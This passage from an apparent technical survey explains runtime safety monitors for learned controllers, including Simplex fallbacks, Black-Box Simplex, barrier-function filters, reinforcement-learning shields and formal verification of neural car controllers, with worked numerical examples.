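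Engineers must also choose the region S. The classic choice is part of the fallback's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the fallback brings the plant to its resting point. A Lyapunov ellipse like the one described earlier is one such part, and the monitor can check whether the state is inside it with one short formula. Jäger and colleagues point out that these ellipses are conservative for nonlinear plants, whose true regions of attraction may be lopsided.

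The alternative is to compute reachable sets. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of initial states and keeps adding the states that the plant reaches under the fallback, until there are no new ones to add. If the finished set contains no bad state, it can serve as S. In the paper's worked example, a quantity has to stay between −3 and 8. Starting from values between 0 and 1, the calculation gives a region from −1 to 2. Many of the states outside this region are also acceptable, but they are excluded because the fallback never reaches them from those starting values.

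Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region while the system runs. When the learned controller first tries to take the quantity to 4, their program computes what the fallback would do from there, proves that it would recover, and extends the region to 4. From 6, the fallback would break the upper limit, so the program searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region and adds it to the fallback as a patch. After two patches, the region reaches 8. These proofs need computing power that a small controller may not have. If a proof isn't ready in time, the fallback takes over, and the system can use the result later. Their monitor reads the proposed command, but a state-only monitor could use the enlarged region equally well.

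A region that is too small makes the fallback take over early and often keeps it in control longer. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) guarded a controller trained by reinforcement learning and kept a robot's deviation from its path below the planned 0.9 m. However, its conservative region lowered the average speed and led to a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, so the fallback drove for long stretches.

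### Several fallbacks

With several fallbacks, the monitor can leave the network in charge if every permitted command leads to a state from which at least one fallback can keep the system safe. S becomes the union of the fallbacks' safe sets. For example, an aircraft flying toward a mountain may be too low to climb over it but still have room to turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16's ground-avoidance system uses one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. A popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and fly it just before it is too late.

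The safe set also depends on circumstances, such as how sharply the road bends. A single region valid for every bend has to suit the worst one. Jäger and colleagues avoid this for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a separate region for each range before deployment, which took about 100 minutes per fallback. During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot could meet before completing a recovery, and intersects only the regions for those curvatures.

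The monitor can choose the fallback but not the road, so it takes a union over fallbacks and an intersection over curvatures. The guarantee now also depends on a correct estimate of the road. Jäger and colleagues found that an estimate averaged over many points of the path can miss a sudden bend, while one based on few points is sensitive to noise and causes needless takeovers.

The simulations used two fallbacks, a slow one with a large region and a fast one with a smaller region. Over 1,000 runs per set-up, the robot had strayed an average of 0.44 m when a fallback took over with both available, 0.41 m with only the slow one, and 0.39 m with only the fast one. Having both therefore let the network stray about 3 cm farther than the slow fallback alone did, a small gain for adding a second certified controller. Recovery took an average of 2.5 seconds with both, 2.8 with the slow one, and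 2.3 with the fast one.

On the real robot, the monitor, which in this design also reads the command, predicted the state a set number of steps ahead. With ten steps, each fallback alone kept the robot within the 1 m limit, but the pair let it stray to 1.04 m on one test curve and 1.11 m on another because the monitor switched to the fast fallback in the middle of a recovery. Every configuration stayed within the limit only when the monitor predicted 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead, although one step had been justified for the simulated model.

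*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses a separate fallback for each of several sampling periods, so that a monitor can choose among them according to the computing resources available. A longer period also requires an earlier takeover, as the car's formula shows.

### Returning control

The induction step applies to each period separately, so the fallback can return control to the learned controller at any check where the test passes. It can also keep control longer without affecting the proof, so the return rule can be chosen for performance and comfort. Many earlier designs specified only the switch to the fallback, and SOTER and *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) both present a rule for switching back as an addition.

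Switching in both directions can greatly improve performance. In SOTER's drone tests, one leg of the route took 10 seconds with the unsafe controller alone, 24 with the fallback alone, and 14 with switching in both directions. In the 104-hour simulation, the uncertified controllers had control more than 96% of the time.

Hobbs and colleagues call a design *unlatched* if the fallback gives up control as soon as the takeover condition no longer holds. This can produce *chatter*, rapid switching between the network and the fallback at the boundary. Suppose the car is 0.705 from the wall at speed 1, and the network always commands the car to hold its present speed. The test fails and the fallback brakes for one period. At speed 0.9 the car needs less room, so the test passes and the network resumes. One period later the test fails again. The fallback takes over five times before the car comes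 to rest 0.025 from the wall, 1.5 units of time after the first takeover. Every switch is safe, but the ride would be uncomfortable for a passenger. Hobbs and colleagues also mention wear on actuators and interruptions to other components.

A *latched* design keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition holds. If the condition is that the car has stopped, the fallback takes over once and the car comes to rest after 1 unit of time, 0.205 from the wall. This leaves some road unused but avoids the jerking. The release condition can also be a fixed time or a human operator's decision. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. A latched monitor needs a small memory to record whether the fallback is active.

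*Hysteresis* is a milder remedy that makes the condition for returning control to the learned controller stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. SOTER's battery monitor has a wide gap between the two, since it returns control only when the charge is above 85%. For collision avoidance, however, Desai and colleagues put the two boundaries in the same place. Their theory then guarantees the learned controller only one period before the next takeover, which would not rule out the car's behaviour described above.

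The amount of hysteresis a plant needs has to be found by experiment. Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned controller when the Lyapunov function falls below a fraction α of its value at the edge of an inner ellipse. In simulation, setting α to 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 made no systematic difference. They attribute this to the certified regions extending well beyond the ellipse, so a robot that has just recovered is not close to the takeover boundary.

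Engineers can also blend the two commands, with more weight on the fallback near the boundary. The output is smoother, but the induction no longer applies directly, because a mixture of a safe command and an unsafe one may be unsafe. If the network steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture steers into the post.

### When two limits demand opposite manoeuvres

Most vehicles have several limits, and engineers want to give each limit its own monitor and fallback. Desai and colleagues prove that this works if the monitored components have separate outputs. Their drone has one monitor for the route planner, one for the battery and one for the low-level flight commands, and the combined system satisfies all three safety conditions. The theorem does not cover two fallbacks that need the same actuators at the same time.

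Suppose a truck that cannot slow down is following the car toward the wall. The wall monitor has full braking as a valid fallback, and the truck monitor has full throttle. The state may lie in both safe sets even though braking leads to a collision with the truck and full throttle leads to one with the wall. Each set is invariant under its own fallback, but their intersection need not be invariant under either, so proving each monitor correct does not prove that the two are safe together.

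Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such conflicts in aircraft. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System considers the ground and other aircraft together. If a low-flying aircraft is on course to hit another, the system discards every manoeuvre that would avoid the other aircraft but hit the ground. In terms of safe sets, this means finding a fallback that satisfies all the limits at once, which is how to keep a guarantee for every limit. Hobbs and colleagues say this integration greatly increases cost and development time.

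The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most critical violation first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify or replace each monitor individually, but the component that sets the priorities becomes harder to verify. The guarantee covers only the limit with the highest priority, so the system may violate the others. For example, an aircraft climbing to avoid the ground may cross a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace. Whether that is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the geofence.

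Automatic recovery can also conflict with the task itself. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto GCAS forbid it during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. The monitor therefore doesn't protect the aircraft during those phases.

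## Rules that also check the proposed action

A state-only monitor has to leave enough road for full throttle, whatever the network is about to do. With the car 0.6 from the wall at speed 1 and a control period of 0.1, the switching rule demands a distance of 0.71, so the fallback brakes. A monitor that also reads the proposed command can work out where that one command leads. If the car holds a command u for the whole period, it ends up at speed 1 + 0.1u and distance 0.5 − 0.005u. The fallback can stop it from there if 2d ≥ v², which simplifies to

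u(0.21 + 0.01u) ≤ 0.

The bracket is positive for every permitted u, so the condition holds for any u up to 0. The network may brake at any permitted rate or hold its speed, and the monitor overrides it only if it commands acceleration.

By the same algebra, a command u applied for one period of length T lowers h = 2d − v² by T(1 + u)(2v + uT) in any state. At speed 1, full throttle lowers h by 0.42, holding speed by 0.20, braking at half force by about 0.10, and full braking by nothing. At that speed and a distance of 0.6 from the wall, h is 0.2, which is enough to hold speed but not to apply full throttle. The state-only rule must require an h of at least 0.42 at this speed, whatever the command.

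The monitor still treats the network as a black box, but the plant must now receive only the approved command until the next check. If the network runs faster than the monitor, the monitor has to hold the approved command for the whole period or check each new one.

### Testing the next state against a known region

The simplest design that Hobbs and colleagues set out is the *region-based filter*. It needs a model of the plant and a safe set S that somebody has proved invariant under the fallback. In every period it takes three steps:

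1. It uses the model to predict the state at the end of the period if the plant receives the proposed command.
2. It tests whether the predicted state lies in S.
3. If so, it passes the command on unaltered. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

The proof is the same induction as for the state-only rule, except that it considers only one command instead of all permitted commands. Either the next state is in S because the filter has checked it, or the fallback is in control and keeps the state in S.

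Hobbs and colleagues simulate this filter on a car that starts at rest, 1.75 from the wall, with a primary controller that always commands full throttle. After n periods of full throttle, h is 3.5 − 0.02n². The filter passes 13 commands, which bring the car to speed 1.3 at a distance of 0.905, with h = 0.12. The fourteenth would take h to −0.42, so the filter brakes. A state-only monitor would have switched at the same moment, because this controller always issues the worst-case command. Checking the command helps only when the controller issues a milder command than the worst case.

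The algorithm tests only the state at the end of the period. This is enough for a car driving forward, because its distance to the wall shrinks steadily. For other plants, the algorithm may also have to test the states in between, as the state-only rule does.

Engineers often test against a set slightly smaller than the proved set S, so that the plant stays in S despite a gust or a sensor error. Hobbs and colleagues add that the fallback should lead the plant back into the smaller set. Full braking does not do this for the car because it holds h constant. A car that has slipped into the buffer between the two sets stays there until it stops.

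### Simulating the fallback from the next state

If S has no usable formula, a *simulation-based filter* can rely on a backup set. It predicts the next state under the proposed command, then simulates the fallback controller from that state for N steps. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in the backup set, the filter passes the proposed command. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

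The simulation has to start from the predicted state. Starting from the present state would show only that the fallback can save the car now, which might no longer be true one period later. Starting one step ahead also explains why a simulated fallback path runs through the wall in the plots of Hobbs and colleagues. The filter rejected the command that would have led to that path, so the car never follows it.

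The car is again 0.6 from the wall, and the backup set is "clear of the wall and not moving toward it". If the network proposes holding the car's speed, the predicted state is 0.5 from the wall at speed 1. Ten simulated steps of full braking bring the car to rest just short of contact, so the filter passes the command. If the network proposes u = 0.2, the predicted state is 0.499 from the wall at speed 1.02. The simulated car reaches the wall still moving at about 0.2, so the filter brakes.

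With a short simulation, this filter is still safe but more cautious. When N = 8, the fallback can slow the car by at most 0.8 during the simulation, so the filter rejects any command that would leave the car moving faster than 0.8. If the car starts in the set that the filter accepts, it will never go faster than 0.8, even when the wall is far away.

The fallback here can be any program, because the filter only runs it forward. In one of the tutorial's examples, a 50 kg spacecraft with thrusters of at most 0.5 newtons has to stay half a kilometre from another spacecraft. Its fallback solves an optimisation problem every second to find a path to a safe orbit. Such an optimiser is hard to verify and may sometimes return nothing. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this need not matter, because the spacecraft can keep following the last path that passed the check.

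### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, build a general design on that idea. In the classic Simplex architecture somebody has to prove the fallback correct before deployment. Here the fallback may be a neural network or a numerical optimiser, and it may be wrong. Each period runs as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a single command.
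2. The fallback adds a recovery plan to it. The result is a sequence of commands that begins with the learned controller's own.
3. The monitor checks the whole sequence on a model of the plant. If the sequence passes, it replaces the one in store. If it fails, or if the check runs out of time, the stored sequence stays.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and deletes it from the store. When only one command is left, the monitor repeats it for ever.

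For the car at 0.6, a sequence that passes is "hold speed for one period, brake fully for ten, then do nothing". If the fallback crashes in the next period, the monitor still has the ten braking commands and uses them.

Mehmood and colleagues call a command sequence *permanently safe* from a given state if the plant stays within its limits while it runs the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances occur. They prove that if a permanently safe sequence is stored at the start and the monitor accepts only permanently safe sequences, the plant never breaks a limit, whatever the learned controller and the fallback produce.

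The invariant in the proof is that the stored sequence is permanently safe from the present state. It holds at the start by assumption. If the monitor accepts a new sequence, the invariant holds because of the check. If the monitor keeps the old one, the plant has just carried out the first command of a permanently safe sequence, so the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state.

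The starting sequence is usually easy to supply. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that it has to work from only one state, whereas a classic fallback has to work from every state that the learned controller is allowed to reach. The second premise is harder to satisfy, because the proof now has to cover the monitor's check instead of the fallback. The monitor needs an accurate model with bounds on the disturbances, and its check has to cover unlimited time.

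A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy the safety theorem. A second theorem therefore gives three conditions under which the learned controller's command is always executed: every command it proposes leaves some way to recover, the fallback finds a permanently safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts all such sequences. No real optimiser finds a safe sequence every time one exists, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

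#### Robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle of radius 10, and each has to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 of another. The main controller steers toward the targets and the fallback steers out of the circle. Both are optimisers, and Mehmood and colleagues deliberately weakened them by limiting their iterations. With seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored sequence brought all seven out safely. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposal 10 times, every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724.

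To establish safety for unlimited time, the monitor checks that the robots' final directions, extended as straight rays, do not cross. This check is not quite sufficient, because two robots driving toward each other on parallel lines 1 unit apart would violate the 1.7 limit even though their rays never cross. This is unlikely to happen in these runs because the fallback sends the robots outward, but the monitor does not strictly meet the theorem's second premise.

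Uncertainty requires more computation because the monitor has to track a set of possible states instead of a single path. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, this took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances. The control period was 0.3 seconds. The sets widen along the path because a stored sequence of commands cannot react to a disturbance, so a long plan may fail the check even when a fallback that reacts would succeed.

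The design can also keep the robots safe but prevent them from reaching their targets. Sheikhi and colleagues ran 20 trials of 200 steps for each group size from 11 to 16 robots. On average, only 8% of the robots reached their targets in groups of 12, and none did in larger groups. The 8% figure suggests that the successful 12-robot run was lucky, unless its settings differed. The stored sequence pushed all the robots outward, the main controller drove them back in, and the cycle repeated.

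The remedy is *command blending*. When the monitor rejects a joint plan, it returns one robot to its stored sequence, leaves the others on the new plan, and checks again. If that mixture fails, it returns a second robot, and continues until a mixture passes. This takes at most as many rounds as there are robots, because the stored sequence for the whole group is already known to be safe. Arrivals rose to 99% with 12 robots, 94% with 13 and 59% with 16. Blending takes longer to compute because it adds one check for each robot returned to its stored sequence.

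#### Aircraft on a collision course

The second study simulates F-16 aircraft in detail, with 16 state variables each, as they all fly toward the centre of a circle. The fallback is a set of neural networks that approximate a very large lookup table of collision-avoidance advice. The table was made for two aircraft, and Mehmood and colleagues extended it to more than two, so there was good reason not to trust it. They compared the networks on their own with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

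| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone broke even the 500-foot limit that defines a near collision. With four, they kept all the aircraft safe but pushed them much farther off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft under Black-Box Simplex flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

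The check for unlimited time is better justified here. A plan must end with the aircraft flying nearly level and the distance between every pair growing for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the distance between them keeps growing once it starts to grow.

The monitor may be too slow for a real aircraft. The simulator ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the monitor makes a decision every two seconds. In those two seconds, one processor simulating all 15 aircraft can look only about seven seconds ahead, but the aircraft need almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. The design would stay safe, because the monitor keeps the stored sequence when a check runs out of time. But Sheikhi and colleagues concede that the design is a poor fit for a system in which checks often run out of time.

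### Changing the command as little as possible

Suppose that the network proposes u = 0.1 when the car is 0.6 from the wall. A filter that switches will substitute full braking, although u = 0 would have passed. An *active set invariance filter* sends the permitted command closest to the proposed one. In each period it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0, with u in U.

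The constraint is called the *barrier condition*. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so on the boundary of the safe set the condition reduces to Nagumo's requirement that h must not fall. Inside the set, h may fall, but the maximum rate decreases as the state approaches the boundary. If α(h) = a·h for a positive constant a, h decays no faster than exponentially at rate a, so it never reaches zero.

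For the car, dh/dt is −2v(1 + u). At speed 1 and distance 0.6, with h = 0.2, the barrier condition is

−2(1 + u) + 0.2a ≥ 0.

With a = 5 this permits u up to −0.5, and with a = 10 it permits u up to 0. The constant a sets how early the filter acts. If the network's actions would hold the car at speed 1, a filter with a = 5 starts slowing the car at 0.7 from the wall, and one with a = 10 starts at 0.6. The smaller constant gives a gentler ride but leaves more road unused.

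With one command, the optimisation only caps u, so its use is clearer with several. Hobbs and colleagues consider a spacecraft whose rotational energy has to stay below a limit, with a separate torque about each of three axes. Suppose it is spinning about the first axis at a rate of 1 (in scaled units) and h is 0.4. With a = 1, the barrier condition caps the first torque at 0.2 and leaves the other two free. If the controller asks for torques of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, the filter sends 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, whereas a switch to the fallback would have replaced all three.

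If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Solvers for these programs are fast and find a solution whenever one exists. Mehmood and colleagues argue that related filters can become unsafe when the optimisation has no solution or the solver performs badly. Poor solver performance is mainly a concern for general nonlinear problems, but quadratic programs can also have no solution.

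Safety therefore requires every state in the safe set to have at least one permitted command that satisfies the condition. The car's h meets this requirement because full braking holds h constant, but the plain distance d does not meet it. Hobbs and colleagues state the requirement for each barrier condition separately, which is enough when there is one limit but not when there are two. If the truck is close behind again, the wall may require u ≤ −0.5 and the truck u ≥ 0.2, so the program has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback for when the program has no solution.

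The Robotarium is a laboratory where people anywhere can submit code to run on a group of small robots. Its operators cannot verify every program, so the laboratory uses a barrier-function filter on the commands sent to the wheels to keep the robots from colliding. The safe set was easy to find because the planning treats each robot as a point whose velocity can change instantly, an assumption that would not hold for a heavier vehicle.

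If there is no formula for h, the filter can simulate a fallback and place a barrier condition on each point of the simulated path. It must also compute how each point would shift if the present state changed slightly. For a plant with 16 variables, this adds 256 equations to the simulation. The fallback must be smooth, which rules out one that jumps between commands.

#### The gap between two checks

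The guarantee assumes that the barrier condition holds at every instant, but a digital filter solves for u once per period and then holds it. As h falls during the period, the condition becomes stricter while the command stays the same. Suppose the car is 0.65 from the wall at speed 1, so that h = 0.3. With a = 10, the condition permits u = 0.5. If the filter holds that command for a period of 0.1, h falls to −0.0075 and the car can no longer stop in time, even though the command met the condition when the filter checked it.

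The filter therefore needs a margin. In general, engineers bound how far the left-hand side of the condition can fall within one period, and require it to be at least that large at each check. For the car, a smaller margin is enough. If a is at most 1/T, the filter can use h − 2T² in place of h, and brake fully once h is below 2T². With a period of 0.1, the margin is 0.02, and the largest permitted command in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A region-based filter avoids the problem by directly testing the state at the end of the period.

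### Shields

Barrier functions suit commands that vary continuously and limits that apply at every moment. But many learned controllers choose from a short list of actions, and some safety rules concern order and timing, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". An inequality on the water level can't express that rule, but a *shield* can enforce it. Engineers write these rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always", "next" and "until".

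Shields came from work on enforcing rules on any reactive program. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to controllers that learn by trial and error. The method translates the rule into a small automaton that tracks the history the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open. It combines the automaton with a coarse, finite-state model of the environment and treats the result as a game. The environment makes the worst moves it can, and the controller wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The states from which the controller can always win form the *winning region*, which is the viability kernel of the finite model.

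Suppose that a tank must hold between 1 and 10 litres, and that the valve rule applies. An open valve adds 1 or 2 litres a second, a closed one lets the level fall by up to 1 litre a second, and the environment chooses the amounts. The calculation works backward from the unsafe levels:

- If the valve has been open for two seconds, it must stay open for a third, which may add 2 litres. Any level above 8 is then dangerous.
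- If it has been open for one second, two more are compulsory. Any level above 6 is dangerous.
- If it is closed, opening it may add 2 litres in the first second. The shield therefore forbids opening it at any level above 4.

At 5 litres the tank is half empty, but the shield blocks opening the valve because the rule would then commit the controller to adding as much as 6 litres. At 1 litre the shield forbids keeping the valve closed. Between 2 and 4 litres both actions are safe, and the learned controller may choose either.

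Alshiekh and colleagues proposed placing the shield either before the learned controller, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. Both placements allow every safe action and work during and after training, although replacing actions can slow learning. The guarantee holds only if the coarse model includes everything the real environment can do. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, so the computation needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the model, not on the size of the learned controller.

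*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

Some shields give probabilistic guarantees instead of absolute ones. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, so a shield that guards against everything the other aircraft could do may leave the drone with no permitted action. A probabilistic shield blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. It usually measures the risk over a fixed number of steps, because a small risk at every step adds up to near certainty over unlimited time.

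A shield that checks risk separately at each step can let the total risk exceed the threshold. In one example, an agent takes four steps, and the total risk of disaster must not exceed 0.1. Action A is harmless, and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1. A shield might permit B whenever the agent could keep the risk from that step onward within 0.1 by choosing A afterwards. An agent that takes B every time passes this test at each step, but its total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. To keep the total within 0.1, the shield has to record whether the agent has already used up the allowed risk. An absolute shield doesn't have this problem, since any number of safe actions in a row is still safe.

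Other recent work extends shields to harder settings. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) handles sensors that reveal only part of the state. It splits the model into parts, computes their shields in parallel and passes information between them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a Python interface for computing shields, and lists extensions to continuous quantities and to plants that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. It also cites two other designs. One replaces the fixed fallback with a planner that accounts for both safety and progress. The other first verifies the neural network and activates the shield only where the verification found a danger, which makes the shield less intrusive but means the controller can no longer be treated as a black box.

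Sometimes no shield exists, because the environment can force a violation from the start. Engineers then have to weaken the rule or change the plant. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses why a given rule has no shield.

### Choosing between the designs

Hobbs and colleagues ran the region-based filter, the simulation-based filter and the two kinds of barrier-function filter on the car from the same starting point. The two switching filters behaved almost identically, and the barrier-function filters were only slightly more cautious. The designs differ mainly in the work they require before deployment and during operation. All of them depend on the model of the plant, so the last column of the table lists only the failures particular to each design.

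| Design | What it reads | What must be proved in advance | What it computes at run time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only rule | State | The safe set is invariant under the fallback | The worst outcome over all permitted commands | Takes over early, even from a careful controller |
| Region-based filter | State and command | The safe set is invariant under the fallback | One predicted state and one membership test | Intervenes too often if the known safe set is small |
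| Simulation-based filter | State and command | A small backup set is invariant under the fallback | A simulated run of the fallback | Rejects safe commands if the simulation is short; prediction errors grow if it is long |
| Black-Box Simplex | State, command and the fallback's plan | One starting sequence is safe; the check accepts only permanently safe sequences | A check of the whole plan, for all disturbances | Loses performance if checks run late; loses the guarantee if the check has a gap |
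| Barrier-function filter | State and command | Some permitted command satisfies all the conditions everywhere in the safe set | A quadratic program | Has no solution when limits conflict; lets the plant out of the safe set if the sampling margin is missing |
| Shield | State of the finite model, progress of the rule, and action | The finite model covers everything the environment can do | A lookup of the permitted actions | Needs too many states for a large plant; may not exist for a strict rule |

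## Why a small, fixed monitor is easier to prove correct

Every design in the last table needs some proof before deployment, about a safe set, a fallback or a finite model. None needs a proof about the network. Three separate arguments support the claim that this makes the whole system easier to prove safe:

- **Coverage.** The proof covers every command that any controller could give, so the network's size is irrelevant.
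- **Size.** The monitor has a short specification and little code.
- **Fixity.** The monitor stays the same when a team retrains the network, so its proof survives.

Each can fail while the others hold.

The induction behind the state-only rule checks every command in U, so the proof covers any controller whose outputs lie in U. The same proof works for a network with 32 neurons and one with 32 billion. A filter that reads the command is also independent of the controller's complexity, because it tests each command it receives. Hobbs and colleagues likewise note that safety verification does not become more difficult as the primary controller grows more complex. This would be true even if the monitor were a large program. The proof still gets harder with every state variable in the plant.

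The monitor is small because it has less to do than the network. In the car example, the network has to interpret camera images, keep the passenger comfortable and reach the parking bay, while the monitor only reads a distance and a speed and checks whether d ≥ v²/2 + 2vT + T². A reviewer can derive that formula by hand in a few minutes. Wassyng and colleagues observe that software engineers mostly look for techniques to handle complexity, when they could often avoid it.

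Lines of code are a poor measure of size here, because the program that evaluates a neural network can also be short, consisting largely of loops that multiply and add. Logical complexity is a better measure. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar summary of a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, one of the designers of the Simplex architecture, defines it as the number of steps needed to verify a program and distinguishes it from computational complexity, the number of steps needed to run one. Logical complexity grows with the number of cases that testers must cover. A network of 32 rectified linear units has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, patterns of active and inactive units, although many of them may never occur. A monitor that simulates full braking for a thousand steps repeats the same few lines a thousand times, which adds computation but hardly any new cases.

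Whether a monitor stays fixed depends on how the team works. If engineers retrain the network every week and rely on proofs about the network, they need 52 proofs a year, while a monitor that nobody changes needs only one. The unchanged monitor also accumulates a record of tests and operating hours, which has to start over for each retrained network. A team can keep its monitor small and still lose these advantages, for instance by adjusting the thresholds whenever passengers complain. The adaptive Simplex design of Maderbacher and colleagues is deliberately less fixed. It enlarges the safe region during operation and needs a new proof for each extension.

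### Proving the network itself

The alternative to a monitor is to prove that the network's own decisions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes three ways researchers had tried this. Open-loop tools check how the network's outputs relate to its inputs, but leave out the plant. Closed-loop tools include the plant, but usually give guarantees for only seconds of operation. Learned barrier certificates can cover unlimited time, but for plants that move continuously, verification had not yet scaled beyond simple linear control functions.

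Teuber and colleagues start from a *control envelope*, which describes all the commands a safe controller may give in each state. They write the envelope and the plant in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with motion governed by differential equations. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any controller inside the envelope keeps the plant safe for unlimited time. The tool ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a condition on the state and the command. If a network's command meets this condition at every state in the invariant, the guarantee also holds for the network.

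A toy example from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, shows how this compares with monitoring. A car sets its velocity v directly and must keep its position p above zero. If the controller runs at least once every T seconds, a safe command satisfies

p + Tv > 0.

A monitor checks this inequality only for the current position and proposed velocity, which takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison. Verifying the network directly means proving the same inequality for every p above zero, with v set to the network's output at that p.

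For realistic plants, the condition contains products of variables and long combinations of "and" and "or", which ordinary network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that breaks the condition into simpler linear questions and analyzes exactly the regions where a counterexample might lie. It handles networks of rectified linear units. They applied it to adaptive cruise control, steering under uncertainty, and networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid collisions. For the aircraft, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the unsafe regions in others.

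Prebet and colleagues used the same approach on a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. In their main case, the car follows another in a single lane and must stay at least one car length behind it, even if the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The proof of the envelope covers reaction times that vary up to a maximum and braking strength that varies within bounds.

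| What they analysed | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control envelope, for a car behind or ahead of another | 67 seconds for four proofs | No collision, for unlimited time |
| Simplified condition for checking a network | 105 seconds | Equivalent to the full condition |
| First network, with two cars | 3.6 hours | Unsafe in 14,917 regions of its inputs |
| Second network, two layers of 16 neurons, with two to five cars | 1.9 hours | Unsafe in 11,059 regions |

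The times are not quite comparable. The figure in seconds excludes the human work of writing the proof scripts, which probably took far longer. The figure in hours is for listing every unsafe region, and the verifier can often prove a safe network safe faster than it can list all the faults of an unsafe one. The listing takes exponentially longer as the network grows, which is one reason Prebet and colleagues made their second network so small. Practical driving networks are much larger than two layers of 16 neurons.

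I would put less weight on the hours than on what the analysis needed to begin with.

Verifying the network directly required the same plant model, invariant and condition that a monitor would use, plus an analysis of the network itself. When Prebet and colleagues trained the second network, they had to repeat that analysis, but the proof of the envelope still held.

Direct verification finds failures that testing misses. The second network had completed 1,000 simulated runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. When Prebet and colleagues started simulations from the unsafe regions the verifier had found, 8,713 ended in a crash behind a braking car. They also point out that a network proved safe could run without a monitor, which helps where there is no obvious fallback.

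No proof succeeded for either network, but a monitor built from the same condition made the first one usable without repairing it. Behind a car that braked hard, the network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With the monitor, it crashed in none, and its average simulator reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

### Sha's model of complexity and effort

Sha turned the argument about size into a formula. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on his own, derives it from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. If a program has complexity C and its developers spend effort E on it, the probability that it runs for a time t without failing is

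R = exp(−kCt/E),

where k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

Take kt = 0.1 and a budget of 10. One complex version with C = 10 scores exp(−0.1) = 0.905. Suppose the team instead writes three versions, each with a third of the effort, and takes a majority vote. Each version now scores only r = exp(−0.3) = 0.741. The vote is right if at least two of the three are right, which has the probability

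r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 0.833.

The three versions together do worse than the single one, even though this calculation assumes their faults are independent. A simple core with C = 1 and half the budget scores exp(−0.02) = 0.980.

The formula is a simple expression that fits the postulates, but others would fit them too, and it is not based on measurements. If the failure rate instead falls only with the square root of the effort, and the constant is adjusted so that the single version still scores 0.905, the three versions beat it with 0.932 and the simple core scores 0.986. Whether majority voting beats a single version therefore depends on the exact formula, but the simple core scores highest in both cases. Its advantage comes mostly from the assumption that it is ten times simpler.

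The 0.980 also excludes the monitor that decides when to use the core, which also has to be built. If the monitor is as complex as the core and the two share half the budget, the pair scores exp(−0.04) = 0.961. The complex controller gets the other half, so its score falls from 0.905 to 0.819 and the core will have to take over more often.

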